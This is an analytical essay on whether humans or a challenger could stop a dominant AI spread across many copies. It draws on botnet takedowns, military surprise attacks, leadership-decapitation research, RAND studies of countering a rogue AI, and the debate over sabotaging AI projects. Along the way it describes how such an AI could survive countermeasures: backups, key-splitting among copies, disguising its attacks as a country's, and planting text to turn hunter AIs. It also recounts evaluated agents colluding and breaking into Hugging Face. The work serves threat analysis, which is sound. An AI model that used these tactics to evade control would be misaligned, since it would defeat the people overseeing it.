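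This result closely matched what the argument from attack surface predicts. The police did not need a separate exploit for each infected computer, because all of the computers relied on the same servers and ran commands from whoever controlled those servers. Emotet was effectively gone for nearly ten months.

In November 2021, security researchers noticed that TrickBot, malware run by a different criminal group, was installing a new version of Emotet on computers it had already infected. The police had taken Emotet's servers and cleaned the victims' machines, but enough people and code remained to start again. Emotet had almost no reserves of its own that February, but an ally gave it the means to rebuild.

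A challenger that destroyed most of a dominant AI's copies would face a similar uncertainty. One complete copy on an offline drive, and a person or another AI willing to run it, might be enough to restart the network. The restarted network would not necessarily be dangerous, though. Emotet could rebuild because there were many badly protected computers and nobody could watch them all. An AI that had lost its data centres would need far scarcer hardware, and its former victims would be looking for the AI.

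### Lumma

Lumma was a password-stealing program that its makers rented to other criminals. In May 2025 Microsoft, the US Department of Justice and Europol acted against it together. Microsoft had counted more than 394,000 infected Windows computers over the previous two months. With a court order, it seized or blocked about 2,300 of the web addresses the network depended on, while the Department of Justice took over the site from which customers ran their attacks.

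Trend Micro, a security company that tracks how many of its customers' accounts Lumma targets, saw that number fall and then return to roughly its usual level between June and July. The figure covers only Trend Micro's customers, but it suggests that Lumma recovered within weeks, whereas Emotet took ten months. The police had removed Emotet from the infected computers. Lumma's operators lost addresses and servers, which they could replace by renting others.

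In September 2025 Lumma's activity fell again. Trend Micro linked the decline to a campaign, possibly run by rivals, that published the names and personal details of people said to run Lumma. Customers moved to competing products. Exposing a handful of people seems to have hurt Lumma for longer than the loss of 2,300 addresses did, probably because criminals find it harder to rebuild trust in each other than to replace a server. Still, the security company Bitdefender reported that infections were rising again in the winter.

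### WannaCry's kill switch

One discovery did stop a large network of malicious copies almost completely. They were copies of WannaCry, a worm, which is a program that spreads between computers without help from their users. WannaCry appeared on 12 May 2017, six weeks before NotPetya, and used the same EternalBlue exploit. Steinberg and colleagues report that it infected up to 10,000 computers an hour and caused about $4 billion in losses, and that its victims included Britain's National Health Service.

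Before doing anything else, each copy of the worm tried to contact a long, meaningless web address, and it shut down if it got an answer. At first it got none, because nobody had registered the address. The most likely explanation for this check is that the worm's creators wanted to avoid study, since researchers often run malware in a simulated network where every address responds. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address on the first day and registered it for about ten dollars. He meant to track the worm and did not know that this would stop it. From then on, nearly every new copy that could reach the address shut down.

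The WannaCry kill switch worked so well because every copy performed the same check and none could be told to stop. Hutchins did not have to find the copies, since each one contacted the address he had registered. Emotet's operators could send new code to their existing copies, and in August 2020 they used this ability to stop EmoCrash from working. WannaCry's creators are not known to have changed the copies already in circulation. Someone released altered versions over the next few days, but researchers registered the new address in one of them, and another that lacked the check did not work properly.

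But the kill switch did not restore files that WannaCry had already encrypted, protect computers whose networks blocked the address, or fix the flaw that had let the worm in. Millions of computers still lacked the patch when NotPetya arrived.

WannaCry is the closest of these cases to what a challenger would hope for. To repeat it against a dominant AI, the challenger would need a condition that makes every copy stop, and the AI would have to be unaware of that condition or unable to remove it. A dominant AI that studied its own code would probably notice a check as plain as WannaCry's, which Hutchins found within hours. An equivalent condition in a model's weights would be much harder for either side to find.

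### How typical the recoveries are

Emotet and Lumma are famous partly because they came back, so they might make large networks seem more resilient than they usually are. Two studies of police action against "booters" avoid this problem because they measured a whole market over years instead of choosing notable cases. Booters are websites that sell attacks which flood a target with internet traffic until it stops working.

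*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared five years of attack records with the dates of police operations and court cases. Attacks fell briefly after a single booter was closed. Broader disruption had a longer effect. When a popular forum shut the section where booters advertised, attacks fell for 13 weeks. After the FBI combined arrests with website seizures in December 2018, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks.

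A much larger international operation began in December 2022, and Vu, Collier and colleagues (2025) measured its effects in *Assessing the Aftermath*. More than half of the sites that police seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, but with 80–90% fewer visitors. Total attacks fell by 20–40%, but for six weeks at most. A second wave in May 2023 made little difference to the number of attacks, although it seems to have persuaded some operators to give up.

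These studies support the view that quick recovery is normal, and that the effects of striking several targets at once last longer than those of striking one. They are weaker evidence about a single network under one command. A booter's customers can go to a rival, so the market can recover even if many booters do not. If the copies of a dominant AI act as one party, there may be no rivals to take over the work of the copies it loses.

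### The attack on Hugging Face

In one case, the network consisted of AI agents. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack.

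Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. It didn't need to find a flaw in the agents, because they were part of its own evaluation. They depended on one company for both their model and the computers that ran it, which probably mattered more than how many of them there were. The LLM-X network, with its copies on other people's machines, would be harder to stop this way.

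The dates also make the case harder to interpret, because OpenAI didn't discover who had carried out the attack until a week after it ended. A network trying to escape could have used that week to copy itself elsewhere.

### How far the record applies

Of the four claims that make up the idea of a single winning exploit, these cases mainly bear on the last two, damage and decisive damage. They leave little doubt about damage, since one stolen account or one faulty file can disable most of the machines that share it within minutes, and restoring them takes days even when the cause is known.

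There is less evidence on decisive damage. Maersk, CrowdStrike's customers, Emotet and Lumma all recovered, but even if strikes like these were decisive half the time, all four would fail to be decisive about 6% of the time. The sample is also not random, because a company that survives an attack, as Maersk did, can send executives to describe it at conferences, and a company destroyed by one cannot.

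None of the targets was a superhuman AI, and the balance of power was unlike the one a challenger would face. Maersk had the support of the law, its customers and several large technology companies, while Emotet and Lumma were criminal operations attacked by governments and some of the richest companies in the world. That such attackers struggled to stop a few criminals for good is discouraging for a challenger much weaker than its target. But the police were not free to bomb servers, arrest suspects in countries that refused to cooperate, or switch off the computers of hundreds of thousands of victims. People fighting a dominant AI for their survival might be willing to do all of these things.

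## Surprise attack, sabotage and the removal of leaders in history

Governments at war bomb, sabotage and kill, often after months of secret preparation, so military history is a harder test of what surprise can achieve than police work. In each of these five cases, one side attacked a weakness the other had left unguarded.

| Strike | Immediate loss | What the attacker did next | What the target could rebuild |
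|---|---|---|---|
| Capture of the Inca emperor, 1532 | The ruler and his retinue, but little of his army | Ruled through him, then through allies and puppets | New leaders and armies, but not the empire |
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | All eight battleships in port sunk or damaged | Conquered much of Southeast Asia | Six of the eight battleships, and a much larger fleet |
| Israeli air strike on Egypt, 1967 | About two-thirds of Egypt's combat aircraft | Invaded within the hour | Most of the aircraft, after losing the war |
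| Stuxnet, around 2009–10 | About a ninth of the centrifuges at one plant | No military attack | All the lost centrifuges, within months |
| Exploding pagers in Lebanon, 2024 | At most about a tenth of Hezbollah's fighters | Killed its leaders, bombed and invaded | A new leadership, with fewer supplies |

### Egypt's air force and the American fleet

On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israel sent all but 12 of its combat aircraft against Egypt's airfields. They arrived after Egypt's dawn patrols had landed, while many Egyptian commanders were still on their way to work. The pilots bombed the runways so that parked planes could not take off, and in about three hours they destroyed nearly 300 of Egypt's roughly 420 combat aircraft.

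Egypt still had its tanks and infantry in the Sinai desert, but both depended on air cover and had little chance in open country without it, so losing two-thirds of the air force crippled the army as well. Israeli troops attacked within the hour, and the war was over in six days. The air strike decided that war but did not end Egypt's ability to fight. The Soviet Union replaced most of the aircraft within about a year, and Egypt went to war with Israel again in 1973.

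Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 also did most of the damage it was meant to do. American officers had thought the harbour too shallow for torpedoes dropped from aircraft, but the Japanese had added wooden fins that stopped theirs from diving into the mud. The attack sank or damaged all eight battleships in port. But the Pacific Fleet's three aircraft carriers were elsewhere, and the Japanese left the fuel tanks and repair yards intact. Admiral Nimitz, who took command of the fleet soon afterwards, later said that losing the fuel would have prolonged the war by two years.

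Japan used the few months after its attack on Pearl Harbor to conquer Malaya, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies, but it could not reach American shipyards. The American economy was about five times the size of Japan's. In June 1942, American planes sank four of the six carriers that had launched the attack.

The American fleet recovered because Japan couldn't reach its sources of strength. A dominant AI with chip factories that the challenger couldn't attack would be in a similar position. If the AI's factories and data centres all depended on something the challenger could destroy, its position would be closer to Egypt's, but the challenger would still need forces ready to take advantage of the collapse.

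### Stuxnet and the exploding pagers

The Stuxnet worm took over the controllers that ran uranium centrifuges at Natanz, in Iran. It changed the centrifuges' speed and replayed normal readings to the operators. Around the end of 2009, Iran removed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Many analysts blame the worm, although these machines also often broke for other reasons. Iran soon installed replacements, and estimates of the delay to its nuclear programme range from almost nothing to about two years.

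The attackers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, could probably have destroyed more centrifuges at once, but that would have exposed the worm. Working slowly kept the exploit usable for longer but gave Iran time to replace the centrifuges it lost. Some proposals for stopping dangerous AI projects rely on this kind of sabotage.

Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, bought pagers because it believed Israel could track its members' phones. Israeli agents sold it thousands of pagers with explosives hidden inside. The agents detonated the pagers together on 17 September 2024, and hand-held radios the next day. The explosions killed about 40 people and wounded more than 3,000, including civilians and children. Estimates of Hezbollah's strength usually start at about 30,000 fighters, so even if everyone killed or wounded was a fighter, it lost at most around a tenth of them.

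Ten days after the first explosions, an Israeli air strike killed Hassan Nasrallah, who had led Hezbollah for 32 years. Another strike killed his expected successor a week later. Israel also bombed weapons stores and invaded southern Lebanon. Hezbollah named a new leader about a month after Nasrallah's death and accepted a ceasefire in November. In December the Syrian government fell, which cut Hezbollah's main supply route from Iran.

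The pagers did their damage through a shared flaw, which Hezbollah had acquired while trying to remove another. A dominant AI that hurriedly changed suppliers after an attack could make the same mistake. But the explosions alone left most of Hezbollah's fighters unhurt. Israel was able to turn the surprise into a much larger defeat because it had an air force that Hezbollah could not stop and already knew where many of the leaders were. A challenger much weaker than its target would not have these advantages.

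### Atahualpa and the conquistadors

In 1532 a much weaker attacker won. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 Spanish soldiers, during an epidemic and at the end of a civil war. Emperor Atahualpa agreed to meet him because Pizarro claimed to come in peace. At the meeting, the Spaniards killed Atahualpa's retinue and captured him. The rest of Atahualpa's army in the area backed away, probably in part because attacking might have got him killed. Pizarro gave orders through his captive for months before killing him. He then allied with some Inca generals and took Cuzco, the capital.

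In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses this conquest to argue that a small AI could take over the world. His other examples are Hernán Cortés's conquest of the Aztecs and Afonso de Albuquerque's capture of ports around the Indian Ocean. All three men had a tiny fraction of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded, and quarrelled with other Europeans throughout. Their weapons were better than their enemies', but not overwhelmingly so.

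Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training in its use would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the conquistadors' other advantage was strategic and diplomatic skill, gained from earlier conquests. Pizarro, for instance, presumably learned from Cortés, who had also taken an emperor hostage. An AI might therefore need only a moderate advantage over its opponents in technology and cunning.

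Two readers, Matthew Barnett and Lucy.ea8, objected that Kokotajlo had understated the importance of disease. He responded by limiting his claim to times of "chaos & disruption", but withdrew that limit after reading three long histories of the period. The best support for his original claim is Afonso, who had captured his ports by 1513 without help from plague or civil war, against some enemies who had more cannons than he did. But Afonso wanted only ports and had more support from home, so his success doesn't show that Pizarro could have conquered a healthy, united empire.

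The conquistadors also had many local allies. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés commanded about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 allied warriors, so the winning side was large. Kokotajlo counts the recruitment of these allies as part of the conquistadors' skill. A challenger might similarly look for allies among people who unwillingly work for the dominant AI, or among other AIs.

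The war also continued after the Spanish captured Atahualpa. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had used as a puppet ruler, escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. He could not retake Cuzco, and his followers began to desert him. The Spanish completed their conquest only in 1572, forty years after Atahualpa's capture. The Incas had found new leaders, but by then the Spanish held the capital and had local allies.

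This case gives a challenger to the AI some hope, since Pizarro was far weaker than his opponent and won by exploiting one weakness. But he faced an empire that depended heavily on one man, and he had better weapons and more relevant experience. In Kokotajlo's comparison, the AI is the conquistador. A challenger would have to win as Pizarro did, but against an opponent with better technology and probably greater cunning.

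### Whether groups survive the loss of a leader

Political scientists have tried to measure how much armed groups depend on their leaders by studying what happens after "decapitation", their term for a government killing or capturing a leader. Jordan (2012) described attacks on leaders as the cornerstone of American counterterrorism policy, but her earlier work had suggested that such attacks fail.

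That earlier study, *When Heads Roll* (2009), examined 298 cases of leadership targeting, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. The Dish's *Cutting The Head Off The Snake* (2011) reports that 53% of the terrorist groups that lost a leader fell apart, compared with 70% of those that did not lose one. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), Jordan warned that surviving groups may become more lethal as younger, more radical leaders take over.

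Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), studied 207 terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2008 and reached the opposite conclusion. He estimated each group's hazard rate, which is its chance of ending in a given year if it has survived until then. Losing a leader to death or capture multiplied that rate by 3.6 to 6.7, depending on how long he assumed the effect lasted. However, only 40 of the 131 groups that lost a leader ended within two years.

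In *Does Decapitation Work?*, Johnston (2012) studied attempts to remove rebel leaders in guerrilla wars. Governments may target a leader when they are already close to winning or losing, which makes it hard to tell what the attack contributed. Johnston therefore compared successful attempts with failed ones, reasoning that luck often separates them. For example, the Mexican rebel leader Pancho Villa reportedly drank at least half of a cup of coffee that an American-recruited team had poisoned, but became only slightly ill.

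In 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003, Johnston found 118 attempts to remove a leader, 46 of which succeeded. The government was about 32 percentage points more likely to win in the year of a successful attempt than in the year of a failed one, and the war was 27 points more likely to end. These effects are large, since a government's average chance of winning in a given year was about 5%. Even so, he concluded that removing a leader is usually not a "silver bullet" and works best as part of a wider campaign.

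### Why the studies disagree

The researchers measured different outcomes. Price reports that Jordan asked whether a group survived for more than two years after losing its leader, and objects that this counts the leader's removal as a failure when the group declines slowly. Price followed groups for as long as they lasted. Johnston looked at whether a war ended, and who won it, in the year of the attempt to remove a leader.

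Differences in how long groups last can also mislead anyone who compares Jordan's 53% with her 70%. A group that lasts for decades gives the government many more chances to catch its leader than one that collapses in its first year. Suppose losing a leader has no effect, half of all groups last one year and half last 20, and every group has a 10% chance each year of losing its leader. Then 10% of the short-lived groups lose a leader, but 88% of the long-lived ones do (1 − 0.9^20). About nine in ten of the groups that lost a leader would be long-lived, so losing a leader would seem to help groups survive.

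Price's method largely avoids this problem because it compares groups that have survived for the same length of time. He also checked whether badly run groups were more likely both to lose their leaders and to collapse. Groups whose leaders died from illness or accident, which has little to do with how well a group is run, were still about 2.5 times as likely to end as groups that had no such loss. That estimate rests on few cases and was only weakly significant.

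Johnston's comparison is probably the most convincing on cause and effect, provided luck separated the successes from the failures. The two sets of attempts were similar on most measures he checked, although the successes tended to be in more populous countries. His method is less informative about what happens after the first year. The three studies cover different groups and periods, so they could all be partly right.

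### Size, age and organisation

Jordan found that larger and older groups were better able to survive the loss of a leader. But Price found no effect of size. Groups with fewer than 100 members did about as well as groups with thousands, whether or not they had lost a leader. Price's finding counts against assuming that a dominant AI would be safe merely because it had many copies.

He did find a strong effect of age. In his model, losing a leader multiplies a group's hazard rate by

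e^(2.17 − 0.073t),

where t is the group's age in years. The multiplier is about 8.8 for a new group, 4.2 after ten years and 2.0 after twenty, by which time Price thought there might be no real effect at all. Johnston's results point the other way. A successful attempt raised the government's chance of winning by about 28 percentage points in the first ten years of a war and by about 46 points in longer wars. However, he had only 27 observations from longer wars, and the length of a war is an imperfect guide to the age of a group.

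A group's organisation may explain these results better than its age. Price argues that decapitation works only if the leader matters to the group and is hard to replace. Terrorist leaders often avoid writing down how the group operates, in case the police find the records, and avoid training successors, in case the successors overthrow them. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path in Peru, prepared none of his lieutenants to command without him, and his capture in 1992 crippled the group's bid for power.

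Drug cartels are also violent and secretive, but money attracts a steady supply of new bosses. The cocaine trade continued after the Colombian and American authorities killed Pablo Escobar in 1993. Freeman (2014), in *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting*, also expects removing a leader to work best when the leader performs functions the group needs. Jordan, whose later book covers more than 1,000 removals in 180 groups, attributes resilience to bureaucracy, popular support and ideology, according to TNSR's *Jordan Book Review Roundtable* (2021). Bureaucracy can help because written procedures and trained deputies allow a group to continue without its leader.

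### Replacing a copy and replacing a leader

A dominant AI could replace a lost leader more easily than any of these groups could. If a challenger destroyed the copy that coordinated the others, another copy with the same weights could load its records and take over within minutes. The AI would not have to train a successor or find one with the right personality. The copies would also be less likely to fight over the job if they all had the same goals.

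Secrecy could still make one copy hard to replace. If every copy held all the AI's passwords, plans and contacts, a challenger that captured one copy would learn them all. If only the coordinator held them, destroying it could erase whatever it had learned since the last backup. The AI could reduce both risks by dividing a key among 15 copies so that any ten could reconstruct it. The challenger would then have to capture ten copies to learn the key, or destroy six to stop the AI from using it.

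A new human leader may lack the old one's talent but is unlikely to share all of the old one's blind spots. A replacement copy of an AI coordinator would share them all, so hidden text that made the first coordinator obey the challenger would probably work on the next one too.

The challenger might gain more by controlling the coordinator than by destroying it. Atahualpa was useful to Pizarro because the Incas kept obeying him while he was captive. Similarly, computers infected with Emotet accepted commands from its servers after police had seized them. The AI could protect itself by having its copies check unusual orders with each other, or ignore a coordinator that might be compromised. It would have less control over human followers. If it governed through a president or a general whom people obeyed out of personal loyalty, replacing that person could be as hard for the AI as for any human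 organisation.

These studies also mostly describe strong governments attacking weaker groups, whereas the challenger would attack a stronger opponent. Johnston included only wars in which the government had the more sophisticated weapons. Price found that terrorist groups were more likely to end when they fought richer governments, which can spend more on hunting them. A challenger that removed the dominant AI's coordinator should therefore expect to gain less than those governments did, even if the coordinator were as hard to replace as the groups' leaders.

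## Analyses of plans to stop or sabotage a powerful AI

No government has ever had to defeat an AI that had spread around the world, so planners must reason from what they know about weapons and networks. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, considers an AI that has copied itself across the world or is about to, can run without human maintainers, and is an imminent threat to humanity. It examines three ways to stop the AI that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and worldwide: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons, a shutdown of the internet, and AI programs sent to fight the rogue AI.

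Each option is meant to reach most of the copies at once through something they all use, much like a single exploit. But people use the same electronics and networks, so the challenger also has to consider its own losses.

### Electromagnetic pulses

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground creates a strong electric field over a wide area below. The field causes a voltage surge in anything that conducts electricity, and the surge is larger in long wires than in short ones. At its peak of about 50,000 volts per metre, the field can put 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long, which may destroy the small components attached to it. The field levels off at around this strength, so a bigger bomb makes it only slightly stronger.

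The warhead has to explode less than about 100 km up for its pulse to reach peak strength on the ground. The pulse then covers more than a million square kilometres, but the field is above three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 of them. Vermeer therefore estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The attacker would also have to space out the detonations, because each one ionises the air and weakens the next pulse until the air has settled. Nobody knows how long that takes. An AI could use the gaps to disconnect machines that the first pulses had missed.

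Buildings weaken the pulse. Metal siding without windows cuts the field tenfold, so the same antenna would pick up about 50 volts instead of 500. Masonry and concrete weaken it less, but still significantly. Vermeer thinks large data centres, which would be the main targets, may be especially well shielded, and many devices also have some built-in protection against static electricity. He sees no practical way to find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. The power grid is probably an easier target than the chips, but a well-prepared AI would have generators.

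Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, is more optimistic about this weapon. He writes that if China attacked American AI development, a small number of detonations would probably set it back by years. Vermeer's estimate is of the explosions needed to damage electronics directly across a continent, whereas Delaney's includes damage to the grid and requires only a delay. A few weaker pulses might stop a country from training new AI systems but leave many existing copies intact.

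### The harm to the challenger's own side

A pulse that disabled the AI's data centres would also disable hospitals, water pumps and telephones. Vermeer argues that the attack makes sense only if it does more harm to the AI's ability to pursue its goals than to people's ability to survive and keep fighting. The attackers would also have to persuade other nuclear powers, because those powers could not tell the launch from the start of a nuclear war and might fire back.

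A simple formula shows how the balance changes. If the AI loses a fraction a of its strength and the challenger a fraction c, then

new strength ratio = old ratio × (1 − a) / (1 − c).

If an AI 20 times as strong as its human opponents loses 60% of its strength in a strike and the humans lose 80% of theirs, the AI ends up 40 times as strong as they are. If the humans lose only 30%, the AI ends up about 11 times as strong. The strike improves the humans' position only if they lose a smaller share of their strength than the AI does.

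The formula leaves out what each side needs to survive. No AI can run without electricity, but people lived without it for most of history, although in far smaller numbers than today. A strike that destroyed every chip on Earth would therefore stop the AI and leave some people alive. But if the AI had shielded robots or stored backups, as Vermeer suggests it might, it could survive the strike, and its opponents would have destroyed their own means of finding it.

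### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself further and to keep its copies from working together. Vermeer considers three methods, which a government could combine.

The first is to attack routing. The internet consists of roughly 200,000 separately managed networks that tell their neighbours which addresses they can reach. Large companies known as Tier 1 providers run the backbone that connects these networks. If all the providers withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But there is no published list of these providers, most are probably outside the United States, and monitoring systems might detect the change and reverse it automatically.

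A newer security system for routing, BGPSec, relies on certificates from five regional registries. Whoever controlled the registries' keys could make whole networks invisible to other networks that use it. The registries are a shared dependency, but few networks have adopted BGPSec. In an unrepresentative 2022 survey, only 15% of participants had reviewed or tested an early version.

A government could instead attack the name servers, which translate web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer considers this method more practical. However, the root servers have nearly 2,000 duplicates around the world, and other servers store recent answers, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. After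 that, people would struggle to find anything online, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly, so the attack could easily harm the challenger more than the AI.

Finally, a government could cut the physical connections. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned, but traffic is heavily concentrated. By one estimate, 50–70% of all internet traffic passed through a single county in Virginia in 2016. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would disrupt a significant majority of traffic. The rest could still travel by satellite, through smaller exchanges, or over the private cables of large technology companies.

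How much that would hinder an AI depends on what it needs to send. If its weights fill one terabyte, copying them takes about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second and about 22 hours over a satellite link of 100 megabits per second. A short instruction to another copy takes a fraction of a second on either connection. Cutting the fastest routes would therefore slow the AI's spread considerably but barely affect coordination among existing copies.

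Vermeer stresses that even a complete shutdown of the internet would only contain the AI, because every existing copy could go on running. People would still have to eradicate those copies without using the internet to organise the effort. The shutdown would prevent the AI from sending repairs to its copies, but it would also prevent the challenger from sending them an exploit, so any attack over the network would have to come before the shutdown.

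### AI programs sent against the AI

Vermeer describes two kinds of program that might fight the rogue AI on the machines it occupied. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves from machine to machine and waste the processing power the AI needed. They would resemble malware that secretly uses other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. They would not have to recognise the AI, but they would have to change themselves quickly enough to survive its attempts to remove them. Their makers would want a kill switch to clear the infestation afterwards, but the AI might find and use it, as Marcus Hutchins did with WannaCry's.

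A "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. It would have to defeat an adaptive opponent while staying under human control, and Vermeer suspects that no program could do both. Restrictions that kept it safe might also make it lose, and without them it could become a second rogue AI.

He does see one possible advantage for the hunter. A rogue AI might have to scrounge for processing power on hacked machines, while the hunter's owners could give it entire data centres. That is plausible soon after an escape, but a dominant AI would by definition have most of the resources, so it would have the advantage instead. The dominant AI could also plant text that turned the hunter against its owners, as Mantis did to attacking agents.

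Both designs also need ways into the systems where the AI is running. Vermeer assumes people would have them, because the rogue AI would presumably have used similar ones to spread. The assumption fails if the AI patches each vulnerability after using it.

Vermeer suggests that a government release the hunters first, then shut down the internet to stop the surviving copies from spreading, and keep nuclear pulses as a last resort.

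### The options Vermeer left out

Vermeer concluded that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide. He thought AI programs were more likely to succeed, though highly speculative. He recommended that governments plan and coordinate before a crisis, and he emphasized preventing one above all.

Vermeer's pessimism applies to fast, worldwide action by one country. He excluded local measures, such as cutting power to data centres or isolating parts of a network, and any attempt to deter, coerce or persuade the AI. He also set aside bombing and microwave weapons, because a quick look suggested that they would be hard to use on a global scale. Some of these measures might work better where people know the targets. Vermeer says that authorities who could identify the right data centres would probably do better to cut their power than to set off a pulse above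 them.

The hard part is finding them all. If the AI has 100 sites and the challenger has a 95% chance of locating each one, it will miss five on average, and its chance of finding every site is about 0.6%. Local attacks are most promising early, when the AI has few sites, or if most of its strength is in a few large ones.

Vermeer's paper gives no probability of success, and it could hardly give one, because its claims about how a clever AI would respond to losing the name servers are informed guesses. Its figures for the reach of an electromagnetic pulse and the number of root servers are better supported, since they rest on physics and public records. The paper is most useful for listing the conditions that must all hold for each option to work.

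*Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a separate essay by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, is more hopeful. It points out that even a superintelligent AI would have to obey the limits of physics, computation and information theory. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post about the RAND report behind that essay, notes the attraction of stopping an AI at the point where it tries to do harm. If people could protect their infrastructure well enough to do this, they would not have to destroy every copy of the AI. But they would have to build that protection before the AI controlled the infrastructure, and a dominant AI would already control much of it.

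### The Robot Insurgency exercise

A government can use a weapon only after deciding whom to attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which that decision was the main difficulty. The exercise ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former government principals or staff, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In each two-hour session, participants played senior national security officials advising the US president.

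The scenario, "Robot Insurgency", began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were occurring around the world, but nobody knew who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading worldwide, had begun taking over factories, and did not communicate with anyone.

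During the first part, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The first and last responses conflicted, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

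The players did find some steps that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of military communications. But a week's delay could be very damaging, because a network that doubled its number of copies every day would have 128 times as many by the end of the week. The delay in the scenario is realistic, since OpenAI took about as long to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

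An AI could also prolong the confusion on purpose. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that an advanced AI could imitate a particular country's coding style and methods. If it persuaded two nuclear powers to blame each other, they might never attack it.

Once the players knew they faced a rogue AI, all four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulses. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and some wanted communications the AI could not have compromised. They disagreed about whether to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines, since people acting on their own might wreck equipment the country needed.

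An exercise like this can reveal decisions that planners have overlooked. One example is the conflict between the possible responses to China and to an AI, which came up in all four runs. The exercise cannot show that a counterattack would fail, because the designers decided in advance how far the agents had spread. The players' pessimism was partly a response to the scenario RAND wrote.

### The claim that AI projects are easy to sabotage

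Other analysts believe governments could stop a dangerous AI by attacking the project before it is finished. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's superintelligent AI project rather than let the rival use it to gain lasting dominance. They called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other.

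A state could begin with covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres or power plants. Stuxnet is a precedent for covert sabotage. Supporters think such attacks would work because training a leading AI takes an enormous number of chips, usually in large buildings that rivals can see. A commenter defending the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's essay wrote that governments already have the military means to cripple any such project.

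RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* supports the prediction that states would try sabotage. In its simplest model of the race between the United States and China, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each is better off choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both do. The model concerns only what governments would choose, so it isn't evidence that their attacks would succeed.

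Wildeford and Delaney doubt that missile strikes or cyberattacks would stop a country's AI project. The country could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move the training elsewhere or spread it across many sites. It could also put its chips underground, where missiles and hackers could not easily reach them. Nuclear deterrence rests on near certainty that retaliation would be devastating, and nobody can be that sure an attack on an AI project would work.

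*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that giant data centres may become less important targets. Better algorithms and chips, and training across scattered machines, may eventually let developers advance AI without them. If projects also became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a rival could stop them only with missiles, which could start a nuclear war.

The attacker also needs to know when to act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that the plan assumes rivals can monitor a project and interrupt it before it reaches a dangerous level. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise says that each side must be able to see and sabotage the other's work, but adds that governments could improve both abilities.

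In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended the proposal against its critics, arguing that it needs the right stabilising measures. The comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests some possible measures. Rivals who preferred the standoff could agree to keep their chips in a few places and leave them unprotected, which would make their vulnerability partly a matter of policy. A misaligned AI that had escaped its makers would have no reason to keep such an agreement.

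Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that China would then attack successfully, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. He counts the attacks as successful only if they delay American AI development by at least six months. Multiplying the three estimates gives about a 25% chance that all of this would happen. The estimates are one informed person's opinions. Two of them concern what governments would fear or accept, and the third, for successful attacks, combines China's willingness to attack with its ability to do damage.

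He also describes a form of sabotage that might need no exploit. If China claimed to have hidden malicious code in an American model, the United States might hesitate to use that model for military work, even if the claim was false. A challenger could try the same bluff on a dominant AI, which would then have to spend time checking its copies or stop relying on some of them. The bluff would be less likely to work if the AI had kept clean copies to compare with the rest.

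### Delaying a project and defeating a network

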